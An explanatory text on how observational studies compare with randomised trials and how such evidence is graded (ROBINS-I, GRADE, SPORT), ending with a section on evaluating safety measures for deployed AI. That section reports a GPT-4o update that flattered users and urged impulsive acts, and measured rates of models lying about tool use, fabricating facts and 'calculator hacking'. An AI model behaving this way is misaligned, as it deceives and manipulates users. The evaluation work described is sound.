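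Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Suppose two treatments each have a risk ratio of 0.80 in trials, but observational studies find 0.53 for the first and 1.20 for the second. The ratios of ratios (trial divided by observational) are 1.5 and 0.67, which average to 1 on the logarithmic scale. The first study overstated a 20% reduction in risk as 47%, and the second found a 20% increase, yet a reviewer who saw only the average would conclude that observational studies are unbiased.

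Wang and colleagues, who divide the emulation's ratio by the trial's rather than the other way round, found a pooled figure of 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), but it was 0.76 for blood clots, 0.91 for major heart problems and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes. A lower ratio for a bad outcome makes a treatment look better, as happened with the blood thinners, although Wang and colleagues describe the first two figures as underestimates of the treatment effect. In kidney medicine, *Systematic differences in effect estimates between observational studies and randomized control trials* found a pooled figure of 1.05 over 56 meta-analyses (analyses that pool several studies). The two designs differed significantly in eight of these, compared with about three expected by chance. Two of the eight differences were in one direction and six in the other.

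The direction of the comparison is sometimes arbitrary too. If a study compares two drugs, either can count as "the treatment", and swapping them turns a ratio of 1.25 into 0.80. The average ratio over many such comparisons will tend towards 1 however large the errors are.

Looking at the pairs one by one is more informative. Toews and colleagues could do this for 28 reviews, and in ten the trials and the observational studies probably pointed in opposite directions. The confidence intervals overlapped in all 28 pairs, but wide intervals overlap easily. Toews and colleagues have little confidence in their pooled figure, partly because only 11 of the 47 reviews they found met their main quality criteria.

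### Does surgery behave like drugs?

Only five of the 106 pairs in Wang and colleagues' review involved surgery. Toews and colleagues found a ratio of 1.06 for non-drug treatments, but the interval was 0.93 to 1.20 and results varied greatly between reviews.

Some orthopaedic surgeons nevertheless think observational studies deserve more credit. In *When observational studies are as helpful as randomized trials*, Beks, Bhashyam and colleagues (2019) point out that surgical trials are hard to design and can mislead when done badly. They identify three types of intervention in orthopaedic trauma and argue that observational studies with the right features can be as helpful as trials. Houwert, Beks and colleagues (2019) make a similar case in *Study methodology in trauma care* and divide surgical research into three kinds of comparison.

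| What the study compares | What mostly decides the treatment | Risk of confounding |
|---|---|---|
| A drug with a placebo or another drug, in surgical patients | How ill the patient is | High |
| One operation with another | The surgeon's skills and preference | Lower |
| Surgery with conservative care | The surgeon's preference and the patient's condition | Higher than between two operations |

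Houwert and colleagues' best example is the broken collarbone, which surgeons can fix with either a plate or a rod inside the bone. In the observational studies, patients who got plates were much like those who got rods, and the results matched those of trials. They expect less from observational comparisons of spine operations, because spinal disease varies so much that the reasons for operating are hard to define. They think an observational study may be suitable for comparing surgery with conservative care if local habit decides the treatment, as with the surgical schools in the previous section.

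They consider drug studies the most prone to confounding, yet the best agreement on record comes from drug studies. RCT-DUPLICATE, however, often compared two drugs that doctors prescribe to similar patients, and its emulations could substitute another drug when the original trial had used a placebo. Choosing between two drugs for the same condition is more like choosing between a plate and a rod than like deciding whether to operate.

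Comparisons of the two designs in surgery have given mixed results. Houwert and colleagues themselves cite a comparison by Shikata and others of 18 topics in digestive surgery, where the designs differed significantly on a quarter of the main outcomes. In another comparison, on breast cancer surgery, the designs differed on two of ten topics. Some of the evidence for agreement is also weaker than it looks. One of the supporting reviews, by Beks and others in 2018, compared trials with observational studies of fractures near the top of the upper arm bone. Toews and colleagues judged that it had pooled outcomes that were not similar enough, and noted that only 14 of its 22 studies reported the main outcome.

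In *A reaction to the editorial “Meta-Analyses and Systematic Reviews”*, published in the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, Houwert, van de Wall and colleagues (2021) objected to a new policy that they took to exclude observational studies from reviews. The editor, Marc Swiontkowski, replied that they had misread it, and that systematic reviews could include observational data but meta-analyses should use high-quality randomised trials. Houwert and colleagues answered that a study's quality, rather than its design, should determine whether it is pooled.

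In the same letter they suggest that a comparison of surgical schools may be more valid than any trial, because surgeons keep patients they feel sure need an operation out of trials. This is a fair objection to applying the trial's result to those patients, but it is no reason to think the result is biased, since they are missing from both arms.

Once a claim that randomised and observational studies generally agree is published, other researchers can rely on it in areas where nobody has tested it. *Operative vs. nonoperative treatment in Mason type II fractures*, a meta-analysis on a type of elbow fracture, included one randomised trial and three observational studies. It cites earlier work for the view that the two designs give similar answers, but acknowledges that it couldn't test this on its own data. It also notes that surgeons may have operated more often on the more badly displaced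 fractures, a situation in which the two designs should be expected to disagree.

### Avoidable errors

Hansford and colleagues argue that when an observational study and a trial disagree, mistakes in design sometimes matter more than confounding, the usual explanation. They cite a survey by Yaacoub and others of 200 observational studies of drugs, over 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from a misaligned time zero. That figure doesn't measure how much the bias changed each result, and in some studies the change may have been trivial.

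The bias from a flawed analysis can be very large. Kuehne and others (also described by Hansford and colleagues) estimated the effect of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. A naive analysis that included immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 (0.49 to 0.64), so the treatment seemed to nearly halve the hazard. When they emulated the design of a randomised trial, the hazard ratio was 1.12 (0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with that trial's result.

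Wang and colleagues give a similar example from Sweden, where researchers used a registry to emulate IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation agreed with the trial's finding of little difference in mortality, with hazard ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, while conventional analyses with time-related errors reversed the association. The hormone therapy studies described earlier are another example.

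These cases are persuasive because the patients stayed much the same while the design changed. If unrecorded differences between patients had caused the original error, moving time zero should not have removed it. However, researchers chose to write up these cases, and a reanalysis that fails to reproduce the trial is less attractive to publish.

### Different questions

Some disagreements arise because the trial and the emulation estimated different things, not because either was wrong. Suppose a drug does nothing in its first year and then halves the risk of a heart attack for as long as people keep taking it. Without the drug, the risk is 2% a year. In a trial that keeps its patients on the drug for three years, about 4% of them have a heart attack, compared with 6% of the others. If everyone in ordinary practice stops taking the drug after a year, 6% of both groups have one. The observational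 study then correctly finds that prescribing the drug achieves nothing, even though the trial correctly found that it works if people keep taking it.

Heyard and colleagues looked for this sort of mismatch in 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. The average difference between trial and emulation was almost zero, but the differences were about 1.9 times as spread out as chance would make them. Three features accounted for nearly all of the excess:

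- The drug's effect was delayed, as in the example, so patients in ordinary practice may have stopped too early to benefit.
- The trial made patients stop certain existing medicines on entry. Part of the gap between its arms could then come from withdrawing the old medicine, which doctors do not normally do.
- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record which drugs a patient gets.

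The first two change the question, and the third is a gap in the data. Use of a placebo control explained little of the disagreement between study types, although Heyard and colleagues had expected placebo-controlled trials to be especially hard to emulate.

They rightly call their analysis exploratory. Ten candidate features give 1,024 possible models, and choosing the best of them on only 29 pairs makes it easy to find a pattern that won't recur. When Wang and colleagues ran a similar search on their 106 pairs, delayed effects and hospital treatment again made it into the final model, but stopping old medicines was not associated with disagreement. The model explained about 10% of the variation between trials and emulations. Much of the remaining variation must be chance, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier result, but other causes could also account for a large part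 of it.

SPORT's intention-to-treat result for surgery and its estimate from patients who chose their treatment should differ even if both are unbiased, because only the second estimates the effect of having the operation. Heyard and colleagues also point out that even nearly identical "twin" randomised trials have produced different findings.

### How much is left for confounding?

Wang and colleagues conclude that observational studies disagree with trials mainly because they fail to match the trial's design, not because they are inherently unable to give valid answers. This seems about right for comparisons of two drugs using good records. But nearly all the tests behind this conclusion come from settings where confounding was likely to be mild. Agreement in a drug trial emulation is weak evidence that an observational study would give valid answers where surgeons turn down patients who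 look too frail.

The lung cancer study discussed earlier gives more direct evidence that confounding matters in studies of surgery. Weighting for differences between patients reduced the apparent benefit of surgery slightly more than fixing the time-zero error did, and it could adjust only for differences the registry had recorded.

Researchers often record too little data to adjust properly for confounding. Toews and colleagues describe a review by Bhandari and others that listed nine confounders a study of operations for broken hips should account for. No observational study had adjusted for all nine, and some had adjusted for only two. Houwert and colleagues pooled studies of an antibiotic powder used in surgery and report that its apparent benefit depended directly on how well the studies had controlled for confounding.

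A careful reader can often spot a badly chosen time zero from the methods section, so it makes sense to check the design first. But a study comparing surgery with conservative care may pass that check and still contain the larger error.

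## How is non-randomised evidence graded?

Many surgical journals print a level of evidence on each article to show readers roughly how much weight the article deserves. A typical scale for studies of treatment has five levels.

| Level | Kind of study |
|---|---|
| I | Good randomised trial |
| II | Weaker randomised trial, or a prospective cohort study, which enrols patients and then follows them |
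| III | Retrospective cohort study, which uses existing records, or case-control study, which starts from people with and without the outcome and looks back |
| IV | Case series, which has no comparison group |
| V | Expert opinion |

Readers can apply the scale in seconds, but it mainly rates the type of design and takes little account of how well the researchers carried it out. The lung cancer study described earlier used existing records, so it would be level III. Its crude estimate of the survival gain from surgery (22.4 percentage points) and its weighted estimate (11.4 points) would get the same grade, although the crude one counts deaths on the waiting list in the wrong arm. SPORT's cohort of disc patients who chose their own treatment would be level II even if the investigators had not adjusted for confounding.

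In *GRADE guidance 24 optimizing the integration of randomized and non-randomized studies*, Cuello-Garcia, Santesso and colleagues (2022) advise reviewers not to rely on such hierarchies when deciding which non-randomised studies to include. Instead, reviewers now usually judge risk of bias and certainty of evidence separately. Risk of bias is how far flaws in a study may have distorted one of its results. Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be in an effect given all the studies of it.

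### Rating one result with ROBINS-I

ROBINS-I is a structured questionnaire for judging the risk of bias in a result from a non-randomised study. Its developers published it in 2016 and launched Version 2 on 22 November 2024 (ROBINS-I, 2024). Version 2 initially had seven domains, each covering one type of bias. A year later the developers cut these to the six below, described in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025).

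| Domain | What assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Confounding | Important differences between the arms that the analysis did not correct |
| Classification of interventions | Patients in the wrong arm, including through immortal time |
| Selection of participants | Patients or follow-up time missing from the analysis because of something that happened after treatment began |
| Missing data | Gaps in the data that depend on the outcome |
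| Measurement of the outcome | Differences between the arms in how researchers found or judged outcomes |
| Selection of the reported result | Researchers choosing among several analyses by their results |

The dropped domain covered departures from the intended treatment, such as crossover. In a non-randomised study, these departures matter mainly when the analysis tries to correct for them, and assessors now judge that correction under confounding.

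Assessors first describe the target trial that the study imitates. They then answer signalling questions in each domain, such as whether the people judging the outcome knew who had received which treatment. The usual answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information, though some questions allow a "weak" or "strong" yes or no. An algorithm, new in Version 2, converts the answers into a rating of low, moderate, serious or critical risk, which assessors may override if they give a reason. For confounding, even the best rating normally carries a reservation about unrecorded confounders, since nobody can rule them out.

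By default, the overall rating matches the worst domain rating, even if every other domain is sound. Assessors can choose a worse overall rating if several domains have problems that add up. They should generally leave results at critical risk of bias out of any pooled analysis.

Assessors stop early and rate a result at critical risk of bias if there is enough potential for confounding and the researchers made no attempt to control for it, or if the researchers measured the outcome by an unsuitable method. SPORT's unadjusted one-year difference in pain, 15.3 points, would probably fail at this stage. The adjusted difference of 10.8 points would not, even though it comes from the same patients, which is why assessors rate each result separately.

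Version 2 also has questions about immortal time, which the 2016 version omitted, according to Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025). In the lung cancer study, an assessor would first ask whether the two strategies were distinguishable at diagnosis. They were not, because a patient who had not yet had an operation might still have one within six months. The assessor would then ask whether nearly all the deaths came after the strategies became distinguishable. They did not, because 156 patients, roughly three in ten of those who died that year, died within six months without an operation.

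The last question is whether the analysis dealt with the problem. The crude comparison did not. Clone-censor-weight counts as a full solution if the researchers measured what predicted treatment during the wait and used it properly in the weights, and as a partial one otherwise. The lung cancer data did not record patients' health between diagnosis and surgery, so "partial" seems the fairer answer. A landmark analysis deals with the problem, but it leaves out early deaths, which raises further questions under selection of participants.

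### SPORT, domain by domain

Among SPORT patients who chose their treatment, the adjusted two-year difference in pain was 10.2 points in favour of surgery (5.9 to 14.5). Two careful assessors could rate this result very differently. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from a published assessment.

| Domain | Lenient assessor | Strict assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Moderate | Serious |
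| Classification of interventions | Low | Moderate |
| Selection of participants | Low | Low |
| Missing data | Moderate | Serious |
| Measurement of the outcome | Moderate | Serious |
| Selection of the reported result | Low | Moderate |
| Overall | Moderate | Serious or critical |

The two-year analysis adjusted for about 20 traits, but not for how much patients wanted surgery. A lenient assessor could say this omission probably caused little bias, because the benefit remained when the four-year analysis included patients' preferences. A strict assessor could reply that people who are keen on an operation may differ in ways that a single question about preference doesn't capture.

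Assessors could also disagree about which confounding questions to answer. An analysis that corrects for patients switching treatment during follow-up must also account for whatever made them switch, such as worsening pain, and ordinary regression is usually inadequate for that. A strict assessor might put SPORT in this category because it grouped patients by the treatment they received at any time in two years. But most patients who chose surgery had it within weeks, so a lenient assessor could treat the operation as a single decision at the start.

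The same grouping affects the classification domain. A patient who began with physiotherapy, got worse and then had surgery ended up in the surgical group because of a poor prognosis. Immortal time hardly matters here, since the outcome is a pain score at a fixed visit and the disease isn't fatal.

Sterne and colleagues treat a gap between a study's target trial and the reviewer's question as a limit on whom the result applies to, rather than as selection bias. For example, SPORT admitted only patients who had already had six weeks of symptoms despite conservative care, and a target trial with the same entry rule would have the same limitation.

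Bias from missing data is harder to rule out. For a score such as pain, Sterne and colleagues suggest that complete data on 95% of patients, or possibly 90%, would often be enough, but at two years SPORT had data on only 83% of its surgical patients and 86% of the others. The one-year result barely changed in the investigators' own checks, but the two-year benefit fell to about 3 points in the harsher check described earlier. The risk of bias in this domain is moderate or serious, depending on how plausible that check's assumptions seem.

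The patients assessed their own outcomes, and they all knew which treatment they had received. Most of those who had surgery had also wanted it. Sterne and colleagues cite patients' reports of symptoms in homeopathy studies as an example where knowing the treatment probably has a large influence on the answers, and a strict assessor might judge patients' reports after back surgery the same way.

There is a good argument against marking SPORT down simply for being unblinded. Sterne (2025) points out in *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials* that an unblinded trial addresses a different question from a placebo-controlled one, because it compares treatments in people who know what they are getting. SPORT's target trial is also unblinded, so lack of blinding causes bias only through inaccurate reporting. An assessor who wants to know whether removing the disc fragment itself helps has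 a different target trial in mind and should specify it before rating the evidence.

Selective reporting is the least worrying domain. The paper reports all three main outcomes at several follow-ups, so there is little sign that the investigators picked a favourable one. But a rating of low risk normally requires a detailed analysis plan that predates the data, and an assessor who could not find one would rate the risk as moderate.

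The strict assessor now has three domains at serious risk and could raise the overall rating to critical. If so, one reviewer would pool SPORT's result with others and another would exclude it, even though neither had misread the paper.

### How consistently do people use it?

Iheozor-Ejiofor, Savović and colleagues (2025), in *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*, examined 492 systematic reviews from the second half of 2022 that used the 2016 version of ROBINS-I. Only one review met all of the study's ten criteria, and some of the tool's developers co-wrote it. Just 1% of the reviews reported specifying a target trial, and 20% listed the confounders that mattered for their question.

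Among the 476 reviews that reported any ROBINS-I results, 11% justified their ratings and 3% gave their answers to the signalling questions. Only 12% linked the ratings to particular outcomes, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a rating applied to deaths, which are easy to count, or to pain. Some reviewers had turned the ratings into points and added them up, which breaks the rule that the worst-rated domain sets the overall rating.

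These figures describe what reviewers reported, and some may have done more. Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues did not repeat any of the assessments. They cite one study that found low agreement between assessors and another that found moderate agreement. In a random sample of 50 of their reviews, none reported how often its assessors had agreed.

The algorithms in Version 2 should remove some of this variation, because two people who give the same answers will now get the same proposed rating. But people can still give different answers, and in the SPORT example nearly all the disagreement is about whether a "no" is weak or strong, or how plausible an untestable scenario is.

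Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, regard the tool as too demanding for many reviewers and suggest simpler questionnaires. They also sort studies into just two groups, at low and high risk of bias. This requires a cut-off, and they accept that nobody knows the right one. They cite three reviews in which a study counted as high risk if it failed one, two or three items. Sterne makes a similar objection to a simple tool for randomised trials that lets reviewers choose the percentage of missing data for each rating, because the harm depends on why the data are missing. The evidence of misuse supports Guyatt and colleagues' view that the tool is too demanding, but a simpler one would make the SPORT disagreements harder to see without settling them.

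### From one study to all of them

GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of evidence about one outcome across all the relevant studies. Cochrane has adopted it for its reviews. Certainty can be high, moderate, low or very low, and reviewers lower it for any of five reasons:

- The studies have a high risk of bias.
- Their results are inconsistent with one another.
- The evidence is indirect, because it concerns different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
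- The estimate is imprecise.
- Researchers or companies have probably left unfavourable studies unpublished.

A high risk of bias in some studies need not lower the certainty of the whole body of evidence. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of steroids for pneumonia in which treatment shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days in the trials at high risk of bias, but by 1.0 day in those at low risk. The reviewers used only the result from the low-risk trials and did not lower their certainty rating. They could have kept all the trials if the two groups had given similar results. Reviewers should lower the certainty when studies at high risk of bias carry more than about 55% or 65% of the weight in the pooled result.

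The likely direction of the bias matters too. Patients in some malaria trials knew they were taking an extra drug, which should have made them and their doctors more likely to blame it for any symptoms. They still reported no more side effects than the other patients, so the lack of blinding strengthens the conclusion that the drug is well tolerated. The lack of blinding doesn't strengthen SPORT's conclusion, because patients' hopes would push their scores in the same direction as the result.

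Reviewers can also raise the certainty of non-randomised evidence. In Core GRADE, a simplified version of the system, they consider going up one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. They do so because few confounders are strong enough to produce such effects. By the formula given earlier, relative risks of 2 and 5 have E-values of 3.4 and 9.5. Babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs (2.98 to 6.68), which would justify raising the certainty by one level.

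The other reason to rate up the certainty of evidence in Core GRADE is a dose-response gradient, in which higher doses go with larger effects. A gradient can mislead if a confounder also varies with dose. Heavier coffee drinkers had more pancreatic cancer because they also smoked more. The full GRADE system also allows rating up when the remaining confounding would probably have worked against the finding. If surgeons operate on the sickest patients and those patients still survive longer than patients who don't have surgery, confounding is an unlikely explanation.

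The argument about large effects applies only to confounding. The flawed statin study described earlier had an odds ratio of 0.23 for lung cancer, mostly because of its time-zero error. Guyatt and colleagues allow reviewers to raise the rating only if the studies have no other serious limitations, so a careful reviewer would not have raised it for this study. But a reviewer who missed the error would have raised the rating because of an effect that was mostly bias.

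Some harms can be attributed to a procedure without a comparison group. Only people who have an operation can have a surgical complication, and almost nobody has bowel bleeding or a perforation in a given month without a specific cause. Guyatt and colleagues therefore accept an uncontrolled study of 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy as high-certainty evidence that 1.64 in 1,000 bleed and 0.85 in 1,000 have a perforation. The same study would be level IV on the scale that surgical journals use.

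### Should it start at high or low?

Randomised trials start at high certainty in every version of GRADE. The starting point for non-randomised studies is in dispute.

Core GRADE starts evidence from non-randomised studies at low certainty because, according to Guyatt and colleagues, the arms may always differ in prognosis, even after adjustment. Reviewers who find further problems can lower the rating to very low.

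Under *GRADE Guidelines* (Schünemann, Cuello and colleagues, 2018), reviewers who use ROBINS-I instead start the rating at high and lower it for whatever bias they find. This puts randomised and non-randomised studies on a common scale and requires reviewers to justify each deduction. A study with unusually little confounding, such as a very good natural experiment, could therefore in principle keep a high rating. Cuello-Garcia and colleagues accept this in their 2022 guidance but say they had not yet identified an example.

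Guyatt, an author of both documents, and his Core GRADE colleagues say that the final ratings from the two routes "should align". An example in the 2022 guidance can be used to test this. Six non-randomised studies, with about 35,000 participants, examined whether taking vitamin D in pregnancy protects children from asthma or wheezing. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76 (0.69 to 0.84). Using ROBINS-I, the reviewers started the rating at high and lowered it two levels, to low, for confounding and selection bias together.

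Under Core GRADE, the same studies would start at low certainty, with confounding already taken into account. If reviewers thought the selection bias was minor, the evidence would stay at low and both routes would give the same rating. If they thought it was serious, the evidence would fall to very low. An odds ratio of 0.76 is too close to 1 to justify raising the rating by a level. All six studies reported a dose-response gradient, but Cuello-Garcia and colleagues decided that confounding could have produced it. If they had accepted the gradient, their final rating would have been moderate.

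The certainty grade for SPORT's cohort depends on who assesses it. If this cohort were the only non-randomised evidence, for example, reviewers might lower the certainty by one level if they judged the risk of bias moderate, two if serious and three if critical.

| Rating of the SPORT result | Final certainty, starting at high | Final certainty, starting at low |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk of bias | Moderate | Low |
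| Serious risk, from confounding alone | Low | Low |
| Critical risk, from confounding, missing data and measurement | Very low | Very low |

The two routes give different ratings only when the assessor thinks the investigators handled confounding fairly well. The route that starts at low certainty does not raise the rating for this.

The case for starting non-randomised evidence at high certainty is strongest when a good study finds no effect. In Core GRADE, such evidence normally rises above low only through a large effect or a dose-response gradient, and a treatment with no effect on the outcome shows neither. The emulated trials of statins matched randomised trials in finding no effect on cancer, but on their own they could not have provided more than low-certainty evidence. The case is weaker for routine reviews, where a tired reviewer may miss a confounder. A reviewer who started at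 high would then overrate the evidence, whereas starting at low leaves a margin for error.

Reviewers use both approaches, and sometimes mix them. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of Chinese health insurance, used ROBINS-I and started the certainty rating at high. *Use of gonadotropin-releasing hormone agonists in transgender and gender diverse youth* also used ROBINS-I but started at low. Combining ROBINS-I with a low starting point can penalise a study twice for the same confounding, unless the reviewers leave it out of the second judgement.

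The certainty rating also depends on the exact claim. SPORT's interval of 5.9 to 14.5 excludes zero, so imprecision is no reason to doubt that surgical patients did somewhat better. But the investigators considered about 10 points the smallest difference that matters, and the interval includes values above and below that. Reviewers rating the claim that surgery brings a worthwhile benefit would therefore lower the certainty by another level.

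### Using both kinds of study together

Cuello-Garcia and colleagues advise reviewers not to look for non-randomised studies of an outcome if randomised trials already give high certainty about it. Otherwise, non-randomised studies can fill gaps, for example by covering patients the trials excluded or harms that take years to appear. They can also replace the trials if they provide greater certainty.

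*GRADE Guidance 44* (Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, in print February 2026) sets out four steps for combining randomised and non-randomised evidence. First, reviewers define the claim and rate each body of evidence separately. Second, they check whether the estimates agree. Third, they identify which weaknesses lowered each rating, since one kind of study may be strong where the other is weak. Finally, they decide whether to use one or both, and how.

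For example, suppose we use the results from SPORT's disc patients to grade the claim that having surgery reduces pain at two years. The randomised comparison found a difference of 3.2 points (−2.0 to 8.4). Sterne stresses that crossover does not generally bias this estimate of the effect of being assigned to surgery. But crossover makes the estimate very indirect evidence about the effect of having surgery, and the interval is wide. For these two reasons, the rating drops two or three levels, from high to low or very low. The cohort's main weakness is bias.

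Heavy crossover would produce a gap like the one between the randomised estimate of 3.2 points and the cohort's 10.2, even if the cohort's figure were right. But the randomised result is also compatible with no benefit, so its compatibility with the cohort's figure adds little certainty.

The two figures estimate different effects and their average would describe neither, so it makes more sense to report them side by side than to pool them. Combining studies helps when their weaknesses differ, but these two share one. Patients in both groups knew their treatment and rated their own pain, so even together the studies can't reach high certainty.

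### What low certainty means for a decision

Low certainty means that the true effect may be substantially smaller or larger than the estimate, so a low rating for SPORT would not be evidence that back surgery fails. Certainty can also be high when the evidence shows that a treatment is useless.

Doing nothing also has consequences, and the evidence about them is often no better. A surgeon who is unsure how much a discectomy helps compared with waiting is equally unsure how much a patient loses by waiting. She still has to advise the patient, and the decision depends on how much pain he is in, how he feels about the risks of an operation and whether he can change his mind later. On the same low-certainty evidence, someone who can't sleep or work might reasonably choose surgery, while someone with mild, improving symptoms might reasonably refuse it.

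How strong the evidence needs to be also depends on an intervention's cost and reversibility. A hospital could try a new exercise leaflet on very weak evidence, since it costs little and staff can easily withdraw it. An operation can't be undone, so a surgeon should want better evidence before offering one routinely.

Sometimes a formal comparison is unnecessary. Guyatt and colleagues mention adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and dialysis for terminal kidney failure. Patients almost always did badly before these treatments and do so much better with them that nobody thought a study worthwhile. Few treatments have such obvious effects. Trimming worn knee cartilage also seemed plainly helpful until the FIDELITY trial found it no better than placebo surgery.

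## What do existing studies show about safety measures on deployed AI systems?

A safety measure is a change to an AI system or its use that is meant to reduce harm, such as a filter, a monitor, retraining or restricted access. An AI developer can send the same prompt to a model with and without the measure, then compare the replies. This avoids Holland's fundamental problem for a single reply, because the developer sees both outcomes. It doesn't avoid the problem for later events, because people react to what a model tells them and may ask for something different next time.

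| What changes | Can the developer randomise it? | Main weakness of the usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The reply to a fixed prompt | No need, since both versions can answer every prompt | The prompts may not resemble real use |
| What some users or sessions get | Yes | The test may measure the wrong outcome or end too soon |
| The model that everyone gets | Only before the full release | Users, prompts and other features change too |
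| The method used to train a model | Rarely, because training is expensive | There may be only one model trained each way |
| A company-wide rule | Rarely | There is only one company |

The weakness in the fourth row arises when a developer has used a new training method only once, because another run of the same method might produce a model that behaves differently. Testing with a million prompts can measure the difference between two models almost exactly, but it can't show how much of that difference is due to the method and how much to chance in that one run. Similarly, adding quarters of data couldn't separate the effect of a hospital's new procedure from the effect of its new manager.

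In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) look for side effects by comparing pairs of replies from two versions of a model. One language model reads the pairs and describes a difference between the versions. Another then tries to use that description to tell which version wrote replies it has not seen. When the researchers secretly gave one version a persona, the method identified the persona in every run, for all 36 personas they tried. They also applied it to real changes, including unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. These were laboratory models answering stock prompts, so the results don't show how often users would encounter a side effect.

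Trials that randomise people face the same problems as surgical trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about studies of whether access to a language model helps people do a task, which is relevant to deciding whether to restrict access. Of the 16 studies discussed, 15 were randomised trials, and the median across all 16 was 110 participants. A developer may update the model during a trial, so that participants in the same arm get different treatments. People in the arm without access may also use AI tools anyway, which is crossover. Proposed remedies include fixed versions of models for research, phased rollouts and natural experiments.

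### An A/B test that missed the harm

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update despite testing it first. OpenAI had run an A/B test in which a small number of users got the new version. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how people used the product. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it based on the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

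An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so confounding is an unlikely explanation for the mistake. The problem was the choice of outcome, because people often enjoy flattery and a harmful reply could therefore count in the update's favour. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards used in training, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve.

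OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. If the share of conversations with sycophantic replies rose from 2% to 6%, a comparison with 1,000 conversations in each arm would have 20 such conversations in one arm and 60 in the other. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it would be detected only if someone counted those conversations.

The company had tested many of the update's changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks the changes may have caused the problem in combination, which separate tests can't reveal. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A test that stops after a few days will miss any harm that a pleasing reply does over a month.

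User preference is a better outcome for checking whether a safety measure makes ordinary use worse. OpenAI reports that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without a later measure called safety summaries. This comparison does not show whether the summaries prevent harm.

### Before and after October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of result, all about replies that fell short of the company's written guidelines or that clinicians thought undesirable.

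| | Fall in such replies in real use, against GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Replies meeting the guidelines in an automated test, previous GPT-5 and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

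The first column comes closest to what most people want to know, but it is a before-after comparison without a control group. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and rerouted sensitive conversations that had begun with other models to safer ones. The rerouting could have changed which conversations the default model received, so those after the update may not be comparable with those before it. For self-harm, the company attributes the fall to the new model and additional safeguards together.

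Messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania are also hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that they make up about 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000. If a detector caught all of them and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 ordinary messages, about half of the flagged messages would be false alarms. A small change in the detector, or in how people write, could then alter the measured rate of bad replies. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

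The automated test avoids changes in the mix of users because both models answer the same prompts. But OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to produce bad replies, so regression to the mean could again exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, but on different ones. If testers keep only the prompts on which the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, although neither is better. OpenAI doesn't say which model's failures, if any, guided the selection.

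Clinicians' ratings depend less on the company's own graders. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies, so their ratings were fairly noisy. It would also help to know whether the clinicians could tell which model had written each reply.

All three measures improved in all three areas, so the update probably made replies better by OpenAI's standards. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI gives neither confidence intervals nor the underlying rates of bad replies in real use. None of the figures measures whether users fared better, and a reply can follow the guidelines perfectly and still leave someone in danger. The percentages also don't show whether the worst replies became rarer at the same rate as the merely imperfect ones.

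### Replaying old conversations

A developer can avoid some of these problems by trying a new model on real conversations before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. After release, they applied the same graders to real replies and compared the two rates.

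The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5. It excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations with GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the results, as bad replies per 100,000.

| | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
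|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

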